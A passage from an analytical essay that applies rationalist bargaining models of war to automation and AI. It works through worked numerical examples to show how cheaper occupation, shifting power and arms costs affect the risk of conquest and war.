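Penalties for conquest depend on outsiders who are willing to impose them, and automation could make outsiders less willing. If, as Coe and Markowitz argue, productive states uphold the norm against conquest because it is no longer profitable for them, they might stop once automation made conquest profitable again. The norm's history gives some reason to worry. *The Return of Conquest?* describes how President Woodrow Wilson promoted the norm after the First World War, when the United States had already finished expanding across North America and had no clear wish for more land.

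Strong powers might also apply the norm against conquest only among themselves. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that Europe's empires did this in the nineteenth century. They denied that most African and Asian peoples had any sovereignty to violate, but respected one another's colonial borders. Between 1815 and 1914 they did not fight one another over colonial territory. AI powers could make a similar arrangement that kept each safe from the others but left them free to take territory from the weak.

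A more profitable conquest also gives the conqueror more to share. In the original ledger, the conqueror lost 30, so it had nothing to offer. With a gain of 510, it could pay two powerful outsiders 150 each and keep 210, or 290 if they dropped the penalties in return. Russia, Prussia and Austria cooperated in this way when they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

States that share the spoils of conquest may later attack each other. In 1939 the Soviet Union agreed to split Poland with Germany, and less than two years later Germany invaded the Soviet Union from the Polish territory it had gained. A power that could profit from conquest might therefore still oppose it, if it feared being the next victim more than it wanted a share. Nearly all small states would have this fear, and they make up most of the United Nations, but their sanctions would do the least damage. Penalties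 for conquest would probably last longest where several strong powers distrusted each other and none could be sure of gaining more than it lost.

### Countries with the least protection

The costs that could deter an automated conqueror therefore come mainly from nuclear weapons, powerful allies or an army that can prolong the war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many have no ally that would fight for them. If an attacker's machines could disarm the resource-rich territory in the ledger at a cost of 10 and outsiders did nothing, conquest would earn 730. Even a country with ordinary resources, worth only 40 under full automation, would repay the attack.

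*Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* explains that countries between rivals have been especially likely to disappear, as Korea did in 1905 and Estonia did in 1940, because each rival fears that the other will take them first. Estonia now belongs to NATO, but Ukraine does not. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for promises from Russia and others to respect its borders.

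Governments in this position may decide they need their own nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks advanced AI might make such weapons easier to obtain, for terrorists as well as states. A country would be most exposed while building them, because a neighbor that wanted its territory would have a reason to attack before it finished.

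## How cheaper occupation changes bargaining between rivals

A power that could earn 510 by conquering a country can usually get more by threatening to do so. Suppose the conqueror in the ledger demands tribute of 30 a year and otherwise leaves the country alone. Discounted at 5%, the tribute is worth 600. Even if outsiders punished this extortion as severely as an invasion, the conqueror would keep 520, because it would not have to pay for a war. The country would keep its government and 70 of the 100 it produces each year, so both sides would do better than by fighting.

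In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why two sides fight when both know beforehand that fighting will destroy lives and wealth. They should be able to agree, without fighting, on roughly the outcome the war would have produced. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred, as well as why the attacker expected to profit.

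### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each person, so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is better for both than a fight, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The range is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of the fight.

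This result needs only a few assumptions. Each side must have some true chance of winning, even if nobody knows exactly what it is, and leaders must not enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Leaders who dislike risk will accept an even wider range of deals, because they prefer a guaranteed half to a 50 percent chance of everything.

The two sides must also be able to divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks governments can nearly always do this in principle by adding money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has made such sales harder, and the United States fought Spain over Cuba that year. But mining royalties and electricity are easier to divide than a throne or a holy city, so the territories that automation makes most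 attractive to conquer should also be among the easiest to bargain over.

### Adding the cost of holding territory

Fearon's model treats each side's cost of war as a single sum. Separating the cost of fighting from the cost of holding what the winner takes helps show the effect of cheaper occupation.

Two rivals, A and B, might fight over a prize worth 1 in total. A wins a war with probability *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. The winner takes the whole prize but spends a share *h* of it on garrisons, police and administrators.

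If A fights, it has a chance *p* of getting 1 − *h*, and it pays *a* either way. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *h*) − *a* to A, which will reject any deal that offers less. War is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) − *b* to B. If a peaceful deal gives A a share *x*, B keeps 1 − *x*, so B prefers the deal as long as *x* is less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) + *b*. This simplifies to *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* + *b*. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from

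*p*(1 − *h*) − *a*  to  *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* + *b*.

The width of the range, its upper end minus its lower end, is *h* + *a* + *b*. A change in A's chance of winning moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. The holding cost counts in full because whichever side wins the war must bear it.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and fighting costs each side 0.05.

| | Holding takes 30% of the prize | Holding takes 2% |
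|---|---|---|
| Least that A will accept | 0.37 | 0.538 |
| Most that B will concede | 0.77 | 0.658 |
| Width of the range | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| A's share if they split the difference | 0.57 | 0.598 |

When holding the prize takes 30% of its value, A prefers an equal split to war. When holding it takes 2%, A expects 0.538 from a war and will demand more than half. A starts to prefer war to an equal split when *h*, the share of the prize's value spent on holding it, falls below about 8%. In the ledger with automated production, the territory yields 40 a year before the holding cost. Automated policing reduces that cost from 15 to 3, so *h* falls from 37.5% to 7.5%, just below that threshold.

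However, fighting costs much more in the ledger than in this example. The war and the penalties come to 230, or 29% of a prize worth 800. At that cost, a power with a 60% chance of winning would settle for as little as 27% of the prize, even with automated policing. Cheap occupation therefore makes an equal split unsafe only if fighting is also fairly cheap.

The table also assumes that the winner pays to hold everything, including land it already owned. If each side starts with half and the winner pays only for the half it captures, the least that A will accept rises from 0.46 to 0.544, so an equal split still stops being safe.

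Cheaper occupation also helps B, because B might win and would then keep more of the prize. The most B will concede therefore falls from 0.77 to 0.658, and A gains little if they split the difference. A gains much more if only A has the machines. The least A will accept is then 0.538, while B will still concede up to 0.77, and splitting the difference gives A 0.654.

Cheaper occupation does not cause war by itself. At *h* = 0.02, A and B still both prefer any split that gives A between 0.538 and 0.658 to fighting. If they both know these numbers, A will demand more than half and B will concede it. Even if fighting and holding territory cost nothing, a 0.6 to 0.4 split would be as good as war for both sides, and better for leaders who dislike risk.

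Fearon reaches the same conclusion about anything that makes war cheaper for attackers. It narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but informed rivals can still settle. He suggests that a narrow range makes war more likely indirectly, by making other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome. For example, rivals may not trust each other to keep a deal, or may not know what the other side would accept.

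### Demands made in ignorance

Suppose A does not know B's total cost of war, *c*, and considers every value between 0 and some maximum *C* equally likely. A's own total cost is *k* = *a* + *ph*, the cost of fighting plus the expected holding cost. In the example, *k* falls from 0.23 to 0.062 when occupation becomes cheap.

A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B will accept any demand up to *p* + *c*, so A can be sure of peace if it asks only for *p*. If A asks for an additional amount *d*, B fights whenever *c* is less than *d*, which has probability *d*/*C*. A gets *p* + *d* if B accepts and *p* − *k* if B fights. On average, A gets

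*p* + *d* − (*d*/*C*)(*d* + *k*).

The last term is the chance of war multiplied by what a war would cost A, which is the additional amount it asked for plus *k*. A should keep raising its demand until asking for slightly more adds as much to this expected loss as to the demand itself. That happens when (2*d* + *k*)/*C* = 1, or *d* = (*C* − *k*)/2. Dividing by *C* gives the chance of war:

(1 − *k*/*C*)/2.

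If *k* is at least *C*, A asks only for *p* and there is no war. The next table uses *p* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.4.

| A's total cost of war | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% |

With the same *C*, reducing A's holding cost from 30% to 2% of the prize raises the chance of war from 21% to 42%. A knowingly accepts this risk because B will probably give in. Even an attacker that could fight for free would not push the chance of war above 50%, because in a war it would lose the concessions B might have made.

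If both sides' costs fall in proportion, the chance of war does not change. When *k* falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and *C* from 0.4 to 0.04, the chance is still 25%, although A demands only 0.61. A would lose less in a war, but it also gains less by pressing B. If only B's costs fall, war becomes less likely. When *C* drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and *k* stays at 0.2, A demands only 0.6 and B never fights. Cheaper occupation is therefore most dangerous when the power making the demands gets it first.

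The risk of war might still rise even if both sides have equal access to the technology, though, because A's uncertainty might not shrink along with the costs. Suppose A's cost is 0.1 and it thinks B's is between 0.1 and 0.5. The same method gives a 25% chance of war. If new machines reduce A's cost and B's lowest possible cost to 0.05 each, but A's estimates of B's cost still span a range of 0.4, the chance rises to 37.5%. New weapons could easily have this effect, since nobody would have seen them used in a large war.

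Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, gets a similar result from a model in which two governments choose the best negotiating procedure available to them. Each can still misrepresent its cost of war, and each can walk out. The chance that they settle a dispute peacefully is

(the two sides' combined cost of war ÷ the extent of private information)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the combined cost is 80% of the extent of private information, they keep the peace 64% of the time. If the cost falls by half and the uncertainty doesn't, they do so only 16% of the time. If both fall by half, the chance stays at 64%.

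The exact formula depends on convenient assumptions about what each government might be hiding, and it applies only once a dispute has begun. In Thoenig's simulations, the chance of war is usually very small, but the concessions that prevent it can be large. On average, the country with the higher cost of war concedes half the difference between the two costs. So if cheap occupation reduced one country's cost of war by 6% of consumption, its rival would have to concede about another 3% of consumption to keep the peace.

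Much of the cost of war in Thoenig's model is lost trade, and automated policing would not reduce that loss. He cites the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, who found that war between 1870 and 1997 cut trade between warring countries by 85%. Rivals that trade heavily would still have a good reason to settle, unless automation also let them do without each other's goods.

### Why rivals cannot just tell each other

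A can't learn how much a war would harm B by asking, because B gets the smallest demand by claiming that war would hardly harm it at all, whether or not this is true. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the German government gave the warning little weight, since Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing.

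A government can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would probably avoid, such as mobilizing its army. Mobilizing works only because it is expensive or might itself lead to war.

Rivals can also hide how strong they are. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese army's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan knew how much its army had improved and, from its spies, what Russia's weaknesses in the region were, but it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight. Russia saw no need to compromise with a country it considered weak, and Japan attacked.

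An advantage in AI could be just as hard to prove. If a power demonstrated that it could disable its rival's robots, the rival would then fix the flaw. The ability to occupy territory cheaply is also hard to prove, though less so. A government can demonstrate its police robots at home, but nobody will know how well they control a hostile foreign city until it uses them in one.

Fearon doubted that hidden strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders would sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Leaders do often change their minds about how willing an opponent is to fight, so uncertainty about costs and resolve, as in the calculation above, has better historical support.

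The calculation is still a simplification, because governments usually exchange many offers, and in some versions of the model counteroffers let them avoid war. Erik Gartzke also argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the obstacles Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises with the same costs and uncertainty can end differently by chance. The model can therefore suggest whether cheaper occupation makes war more likely, but it cannot predict a particular war.

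### When the loser would lose more than territory

So far B has risked losing only the prize and what it spends on fighting. People whose labor a conqueror does not need could lose much more. Suppose B would also lose 0.5 in lives and freedom if defeated. Because A has a 60% chance of winning, this adds 0.3 to B's expected loss from fighting. When holding takes 2% of the prize, the most B will concede rises from 0.658 to 0.958. A still accepts anything above 0.538, so the bargaining range widens from 0.12 to 0.42, which is slightly wider than it was before occupation became cheap.

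War could also become much less likely when A is unsure of B's cost. If A's cost is 0.062 and it thinks B's is between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of war is about 5%, compared with 42% when A thought B's cost was between 0 and 0.4. But A would demand 92% of the prize and B would probably hand it over, so a fall in the number of wars wouldn't mean the world had become safer.

B might refuse for reasons the calculation leaves out. It might doubt that A would stop at 92%. And if its people fought desperately enough to cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, A would accept as little as 44%, and an equal split would be safe again.

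How much B values its land is different from how much it fears what defeat would bring. PoliSciData's *High Stakes Can Reduce War Risk* summarizes a finding by Iris Malone and William Spaniel that valuing the prize more can make war less likely when a state is unsure of its opponent's material costs. The demand model shows one way this can happen, because it measures costs relative to the prize. If B values the land twice as much, the same losses are half as large relative to the land's value, and *C* falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With *k* at 0.1, A demands less and the chance of war drops from 37.5% to 25%.

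If A instead comes to value the land twice as much, *k* falls to 0.05 and the chance of war rises to 44%. Automated production could have this effect by letting A earn more from B's land. It can thus make war more likely even if fighting and policing cost as much as before.

### Evidence from drones

No state has ever occupied territory cheaply with automated forces, so nobody can observe directly whether doing so leads to more wars. The closest evidence comes from drones, which make it easier to start using force but do little to hold territory.

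*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reports that many critics share Gartzke's expectation that governments will use force more readily when they risk only machines. Surveys have generally found that Americans are more willing to support sending drones than sending people.

This may partly reflect what people assume about the mission, since leaders may choose drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for soldiers. To separate the weapon from the situation, researchers in three later survey experiments told people that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or ground troops. Support for military action was then the same for both.

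States can use force more often without fighting larger wars. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) predicted that as drones spread, military confrontations would become more frequent but would seldom escalate. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

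These two incidents differed in more than the aircraft, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea under controlled conditions in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each half an hour to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance plane flying over an ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a drone, and the other three learned that it had carried four people, all of whom had died.

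All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes in retaliation. None of the four that lost a drone did. They preferred diplomacy, changes to later flights or a show of force. If the type of plane had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. But the teams were small, they faced no live opponent, and they were advising a military commander, whereas a president might worry more about public opinion.

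Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) draws on these games, survey experiments and historical cases. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks drones lead governments to use force where they would not have sent people, though the confrontations have not necessarily escalated. He also warns of moral hazard, where leaders may start more confrontations because they think drones make doing so less risky. About 100 countries now have access to military drones.

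A state's enemies are also more willing to attack its drones than its crewed aircraft. In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed plane. Amer Alnajar, who cites this result in a review, objects that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether more frequent but milder confrontations increase or reduce total violence. They could do either. If states used force three times as often and each use did half as much harm, for example, total harm would rise by 50%. Alnajar also points out that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones "reduce the bargaining range in which rivals can find peaceful negotiated settlements", which is what the model predicts when states lose less by fighting.

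Drones might also win concessions without any fighting. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that they allow states to make cheap but believable threats against opponents that have no drones, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. This seems to contradict Gartzke's view that a government risking only machines proves little about its resolve, but both can be right because opponents differ. A threat that costs little to carry out is easy to believe, so a weak opponent may give in at once. An opponent that can shoot down the drones and keep going will still want to know how much the other side is willing to lose.

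The research on drones is therefore reasonable evidence that cheaper force leads to more frequent small confrontations, but it provides much less evidence about conquest. Governments have shown restraint after losing a drone, but an invaded country is losing its land and perhaps its people, and has no similar reason to hold back. Drones also mainly reduce the cost of fighting, *a*, whereas automated policing would reduce *h*, which matters only to a power that intends to stay.

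### An early application to AI

The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an undated blog essay, applies the same theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The essay considers two rival states, a Hegemon and a Challenger, and assumes that the AI reliably does what its owners want. It starts from the premise, taken from the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, that rational opponents go to war only if the cost is not overwhelming and they cannot reach an enforceable agreement that benefits both.

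The Metasophist argues that AGI would make both conditions easier to meet. A state could copy its AI at no cost, and might believe it could confine a war to computer networks, with few deaths. An AI hidden in a rival's radar or communications could also be impossible to detect, so neither side could check that the other was keeping a promise not to attack. The essay still concludes that AGI would not greatly increase the chance of war, and it considers very fast and slower AI progress separately.

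If AI improves slowly, several states may have systems of similar quality. The Metasophist suggests that AI might then help defenders more than attackers, for example by finding and fixing flaws in their software. States might also hesitate to use their best systems for fear that a rival would capture and copy them. But they could still end up in a long, hidden conflict, doing each other many small injuries that are hard to trace. Lin-Greenberg describes a similar pattern of frequent, limited confrontations, but a hidden conflict would be harder to settle because the victim might not know whom to bargain with.

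If AI improves very quickly, one state could gain a permanent lead before its rivals can respond. The Metasophist expects this to make war less likely, since a much weaker country could not stop the leader by attacking. However, secret research could leave the two sides with very different estimates of the lead, and they might miscalculate.

The share of the prize that A would lose to occupying B affects the terms of peace, though the essay does not discuss it. If A is certain to win, war is worth 1 − *h* − *a* to it, where *h* and *a* are the shares of the prize it would lose to holding it and to fighting. If fighting takes 5%, A would accept no less than 65% of the prize when holding takes 30%, and no less than 93% when holding takes 2%. A well-informed B would give up that much without a fight. The Metasophist is pessimistic about this case for the related reason that states and groups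 with unchecked power have rarely been benign.

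## Distrust, shifting power and the cost of staying armed

Well-informed rivals can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, but no court can make a government keep its promises to a country it has become more powerful than. A commitment problem arises when at least one side cannot trust the other to keep such a deal later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that such distrust explains wars that the two sides' ignorance about each other cannot. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to learn how strong and determined the other was. Before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating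 him".

Cheap occupation makes these problems harder to solve, whether or not one side is growing stronger.

### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, each loses 0.05, and the winner spends a share of the prize on holding it. B now has a 60% chance of winning a war, but A's AI program will soon reverse the odds.

| | Holding takes 30% of the prize | Holding takes 2% |
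|---|---|---|
| What B can get by fighting now | 0.37 | 0.538 |
| What A can get by fighting later | 0.37 | 0.538 |
| Most that A will leave B later | 0.63 | 0.462 |

When holding conquests takes a lot of resources, B can wait, because A will still prefer letting B keep as much as 0.63 to fighting for more. When holding them takes few resources, B can get 0.538 by attacking now but keep at most 0.462 by waiting, so it attacks.

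Both sides lose by fighting now, since each would do better if B kept 0.56 of the prize forever and A kept 0.44. But A would break that deal as soon as it could get 0.538 by force. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to guarantee its future restraint and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee would be worthless.

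Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the value peace saves. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, A's chance of winning is *p*, and it will rise by Δ. B can get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) by fighting now. After the shift, A can get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) by fighting, so B can keep at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, B attacks when the first amount is larger than what it could keep later, which simplifies to

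Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If we separate the holding cost *h* from the fighting costs *a* and *b*, the condition for war becomes Δ(1 − *h*) > *h* + *a* + *b*. The right-hand side is the width of the bargaining range, which was 0.40 when the holding cost was high and 0.12 when it was low. A lower holding cost therefore reduces the smallest shift that triggers war from about 57 percentage points to about 12.

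A could try to compensate B in advance. Suppose a share of the prize next year is worth 90% as much as the same share now. If A gave B the entire prize for the first year, B's average share would rise from 0.462 to 0.516, still less than the 0.538 it expects from war. A slower shift would leave more time for compensation. If A's chance of winning rose by two percentage points a year for ten years, B could take 83% of the prize in the first year and 66% in the tenth, and neither side would do better by attacking.

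An advantage to striking first can cause war in the same way, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If attacking first improves either side's chance of winning by *f*, the two sides cannot trust any division of the prize when 2*f*(1 − *h*) > *h* + *a* + *b*. When a conquest is easy to hold, the level of *f* above which this happens falls from about 29 percentage points to about 6. A secret method of disabling a rival's robots might easily improve the chance of winning by 6 points, and the government that had it would want to use it before the rival fixed the flaw.

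War ends this distrust only if the winner can stop the loser from recovering. The Allies defeated Germany in 1918 but occupied only a small part of it, and 22 years later Germany conquered France. A winner with cheap automated policing could occupy the loser for as long as it feared a revival, which would make war look more like a permanent solution.

### How quickly AI could shift power

Economic growth has seldom shifted power fast enough to cause this problem. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". A country whose economy grows 5% a year would need about 14 years to double its size relative to a rival with no growth.

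AI progress might be less gradual. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. The evaluation group METR analyzed the figures for 13 models, all tested by OpenAI on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported that loss had been falling at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. If this pace lasted, a one-year delay would leave a rival about seven times as far behind on this measure as it used to.

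The jump may not last, though. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the jump was two years of delayed progress arriving at once.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader capability measures do not show the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation,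 METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The data are even weaker evidence about the balance of power between states, because they come from one company and do not measure weapons, factories or armies. Faster progress shifts military power only if one side pulls ahead and can turn its lead into usable force before the other catches up. METR's analysis therefore makes a sudden shift more plausible but does not show that one has begun. When occupation takes fewer resources, a smaller shift in power can lead to war, so even a moderate lead could become dangerous.

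Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. If developers in rival countries all kept to these limits, power might shift more slowly. But according to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that limiting pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

### Concessions that strengthen a rival

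The deal itself can also shift power. A country that gives up land or mines loses the income from them and makes its rival stronger for the next dispute. It might therefore think it better to fight at once than to give in to a rival that will soon demand more.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this is usually wrong. In his model, one state proposes a new border each period, and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on the territory it held in the previous period. If power changes smoothly with territory, war never happens. Instead, the proposing state takes slices that are each too small to fight over, a method known as salami tactics.

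Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and a war would cost the defender as much as one year's income from all the disputed land. If income next year is worth 90% as much as income now, the aggressor can take 1% of the land each year without provoking a war. If land had no effect on power, the aggressor could take 10% at once, and then no more. Worry about the future therefore makes the defender refuse larger demands, but after ten years it has still lost 10% of the land, and the demands continue. If cheap defensive robots halved the defender's cost of war, the aggressor could take only 0.5% a year.

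If extra territory improves a state's military odds only a little, the border eventually settles near an equal division, but if it improves them a lot, the larger state gradually takes nearly everything. Automation could make the second outcome more likely, because a state that gained land and energy might use them to build robot soldiers within months, without waiting for its population to grow.

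Concessions are more likely to cause war when a small piece of territory gives whoever holds it a sudden jump in power. Examples include a mountain pass, the far bank of a river and the Golan Heights, which Israel and Syria fought over in 1967. A rare-earth mine or chip plant that supplied materials or parts for most of a country's weapons might have the same effect.

In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in power can cause war if the states care enough about the future. Powell showed that this depends partly on who makes the offers. If the state that must make concessions also makes the offers, it keeps most of what peace saves, and the jump must be as large as the sudden shift in the earlier example to cause war. With the same costs, that is about 57 points when the cost of holding conquered territory is high and 12 when it is low.

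### Holding a rival back

A strong state that fears a growing rival could try to slow the rival's growth. Monteiro and Debs argue that trying to do so can itself lead to war, because the stronger state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its control over resources and trade. The rival expects to lose much of what it produces, so it invests less than it otherwise would.

For example, suppose a country that invests *I* produces 20√*I*. If it can keep everything, its best choice is to invest 100 and produce 200, for a net output of 100. If it expects to keep only 60% of what it produces, it invests 36, and net output falls to 84. At 30%, it invests only 9, and net output falls to 51. Peace therefore wastes 16 at 60% and 49 at 30%. A war that cost the two sides a total of 30 could be worth fighting at 30% but not at 60%.

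In the model, the share a country can keep depends on its military strength, so the weakest countries lose the most by staying at peace. A weak country may therefore attack even though its odds are poor and its power is rising. In Powell's account of preventive war, by contrast, the declining state attacks.

Monteiro and Debs apply the argument to Japan. Its economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, but the country imported much of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japan began a military advance into Southeast Asia, the United States stopped selling it oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

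Monteiro and Debs do not claim economics alone caused the war. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, so the case does not show how a peaceful country would react. American export controls on AI chips are the closest current parallel, but they restrict one technology, while a lack of oil threatened Japan's whole economy and its navy. Monteiro and Debs also think institutions such as the World Trade Organization reduce the danger because they make it harder for a strong state to single out one rival.

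Cheaper occupation would increase the danger of war. In their model, a war imposes costs on both sides in every later period, and the expense of holding conquered territory would be part of the conqueror's costs. If that expense fell, a smaller loss of growth could make war worthwhile. A leading power that lets a rival grow freely may later be at the rival's mercy, but if it restricts the rival too severely, the rival may decide it has little to gain from peace.

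### The cost of armed peace

Two powers can also find war cheaper than peace when neither is growing stronger relative to the other, because peace requires both to keep paying for forces to deter each other. Most bargaining models ignore this expense, but Powell included it in a model he first published in 1993.

Suppose a prize yields 1 each period, and a payoff next period is worth 0.9 as much as one now. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Each side spends 0.1 per period on arms, so their combined spending is worth 2 by the same calculation. A war would be a one-time loss of 1 and would end the need for arms, but the winner would have to hold the loser's territory.

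| | Armed peace | War, holding at 0.3 a period | War, holding at 0.02 a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fighting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding the loser | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |
| **Total cost** | **2** | **4** | **1.2** |
| Value left from the prize | 8 | 6 | 8.8 |

If the sides are equally strong and split the losses from fighting, each expects 4 from an armed peace. Each expects 3 from war when holding conquered territory takes many resources, but 4.4 when it takes few, so both prefer war when it takes few. Concessions cannot change this, because an armed peace leaves only 8 to divide and the two sides together expect 8.8 from war. An unarmed peace would leave 10, but neither side dares to disarm.

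In Powell's model, if both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, at least one prefers war when the share of resources lost to war is less than the combined share spent on arms. If attackers have an advantage, war can be attractive even when the share lost is somewhat larger. If occupation took fewer resources, spending on arms might also increase, since a rival with more to gain from winning is harder to deter.

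The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued in 2000 that caring more about the future can make war more likely, because a victory saves arms spending for longer. The example shows how strong this effect can be:

| Value now of 1 next period | Cost of armed peace | War, holding at 0.3 | War, holding at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 31 | 3 |

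If machines could double every period, rivals would value future savings much less, as in the top row, and war would not be cheaper than peace even if occupation cost nothing. The danger of war would rise once rapid growth ended and interest rates fell. Powers that had run out of unclaimed land and energy might then expect to guard the same borders against each other for centuries.

Leaders have considered going to war to escape the cost of staying armed. In 1953, when the United States was spending about 14% of its output on defense, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", and that the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The two countries stayed armed for almost four more decades without fighting each other directly,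 and nuclear weapons soon made war far more harmful than any amount of arms spending.

Andrew Coe, who co-wrote the study of Persian Gulf oil, has argued more broadly that states may fight because peace is expensive. The American invasion of Iraq shows how badly governments can misjudge whether war or peace would cost more. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that, as things looked in early 2003, continuing to contain Saddam Hussein's government would have cost nearly $300 billion. Views held before the invasion implied that a war would cost between $100 billion and $870 billion, and actual spending ended up near the top of that range.

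Most countries spend too little on arms for the argument to apply today. The world spent about 2.5% of its output on armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If the prize in the example is everything the two sides produce, at that rate they would together spend 0.25 on arms, less than the fighting alone would cost. AI rivals might spend much more if the larger force nearly always won.

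### Arms limits, other enemies and the losers

Rivals could make peace cheaper by agreeing to limit their arms. In the example, war costs 1.2 when occupation is cheap, so peace would again cost less than war if a treaty cut each side's arms spending from 0.1 to less than 0.06 per period. Each side would have to be sure that the other was complying, because a secret buildup could let the other side win a war. Inspectors would also have to watch civilian factories if those could switch to making weapons within days, though AI systems might help with monitoring and enforcement.

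In a later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon studies arming and war together and treats arms as one of the costs of having no common government over states. States can also escape that cost without war, but only through an arrangement that protects those that disarm from those that cheat.

Victory might also save less than it appears to. If the winner still had to spend 0.1 per period on deterring other countries, the war would cost 2.2, slightly more than an armed peace. In a world of ten similar powers, defeating one would let the winner disarm only a little, and the other eight might arm more heavily against it. The saving would be greatest if the war were between the last two powers.

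A winner may need forces against enemies at home as well. Powell shows that domestic rivalry can cause a war that a united country would avoid. Suppose the faction in power gets 80% of the country's income and the opposition gets 20%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it makes a deal with another country, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Its country has a 60% chance of winning. If war uses up 12% of the prize, the faction will reject any deal that gives its country less than 78% of the prize, while the other country will concede at most 65%. If war uses up 40%, the faction will accept 53% and the other country will concede up to 76%, so they can settle. It is therefore easier for leaders to go to war to stay in power when war uses up less of the prize.

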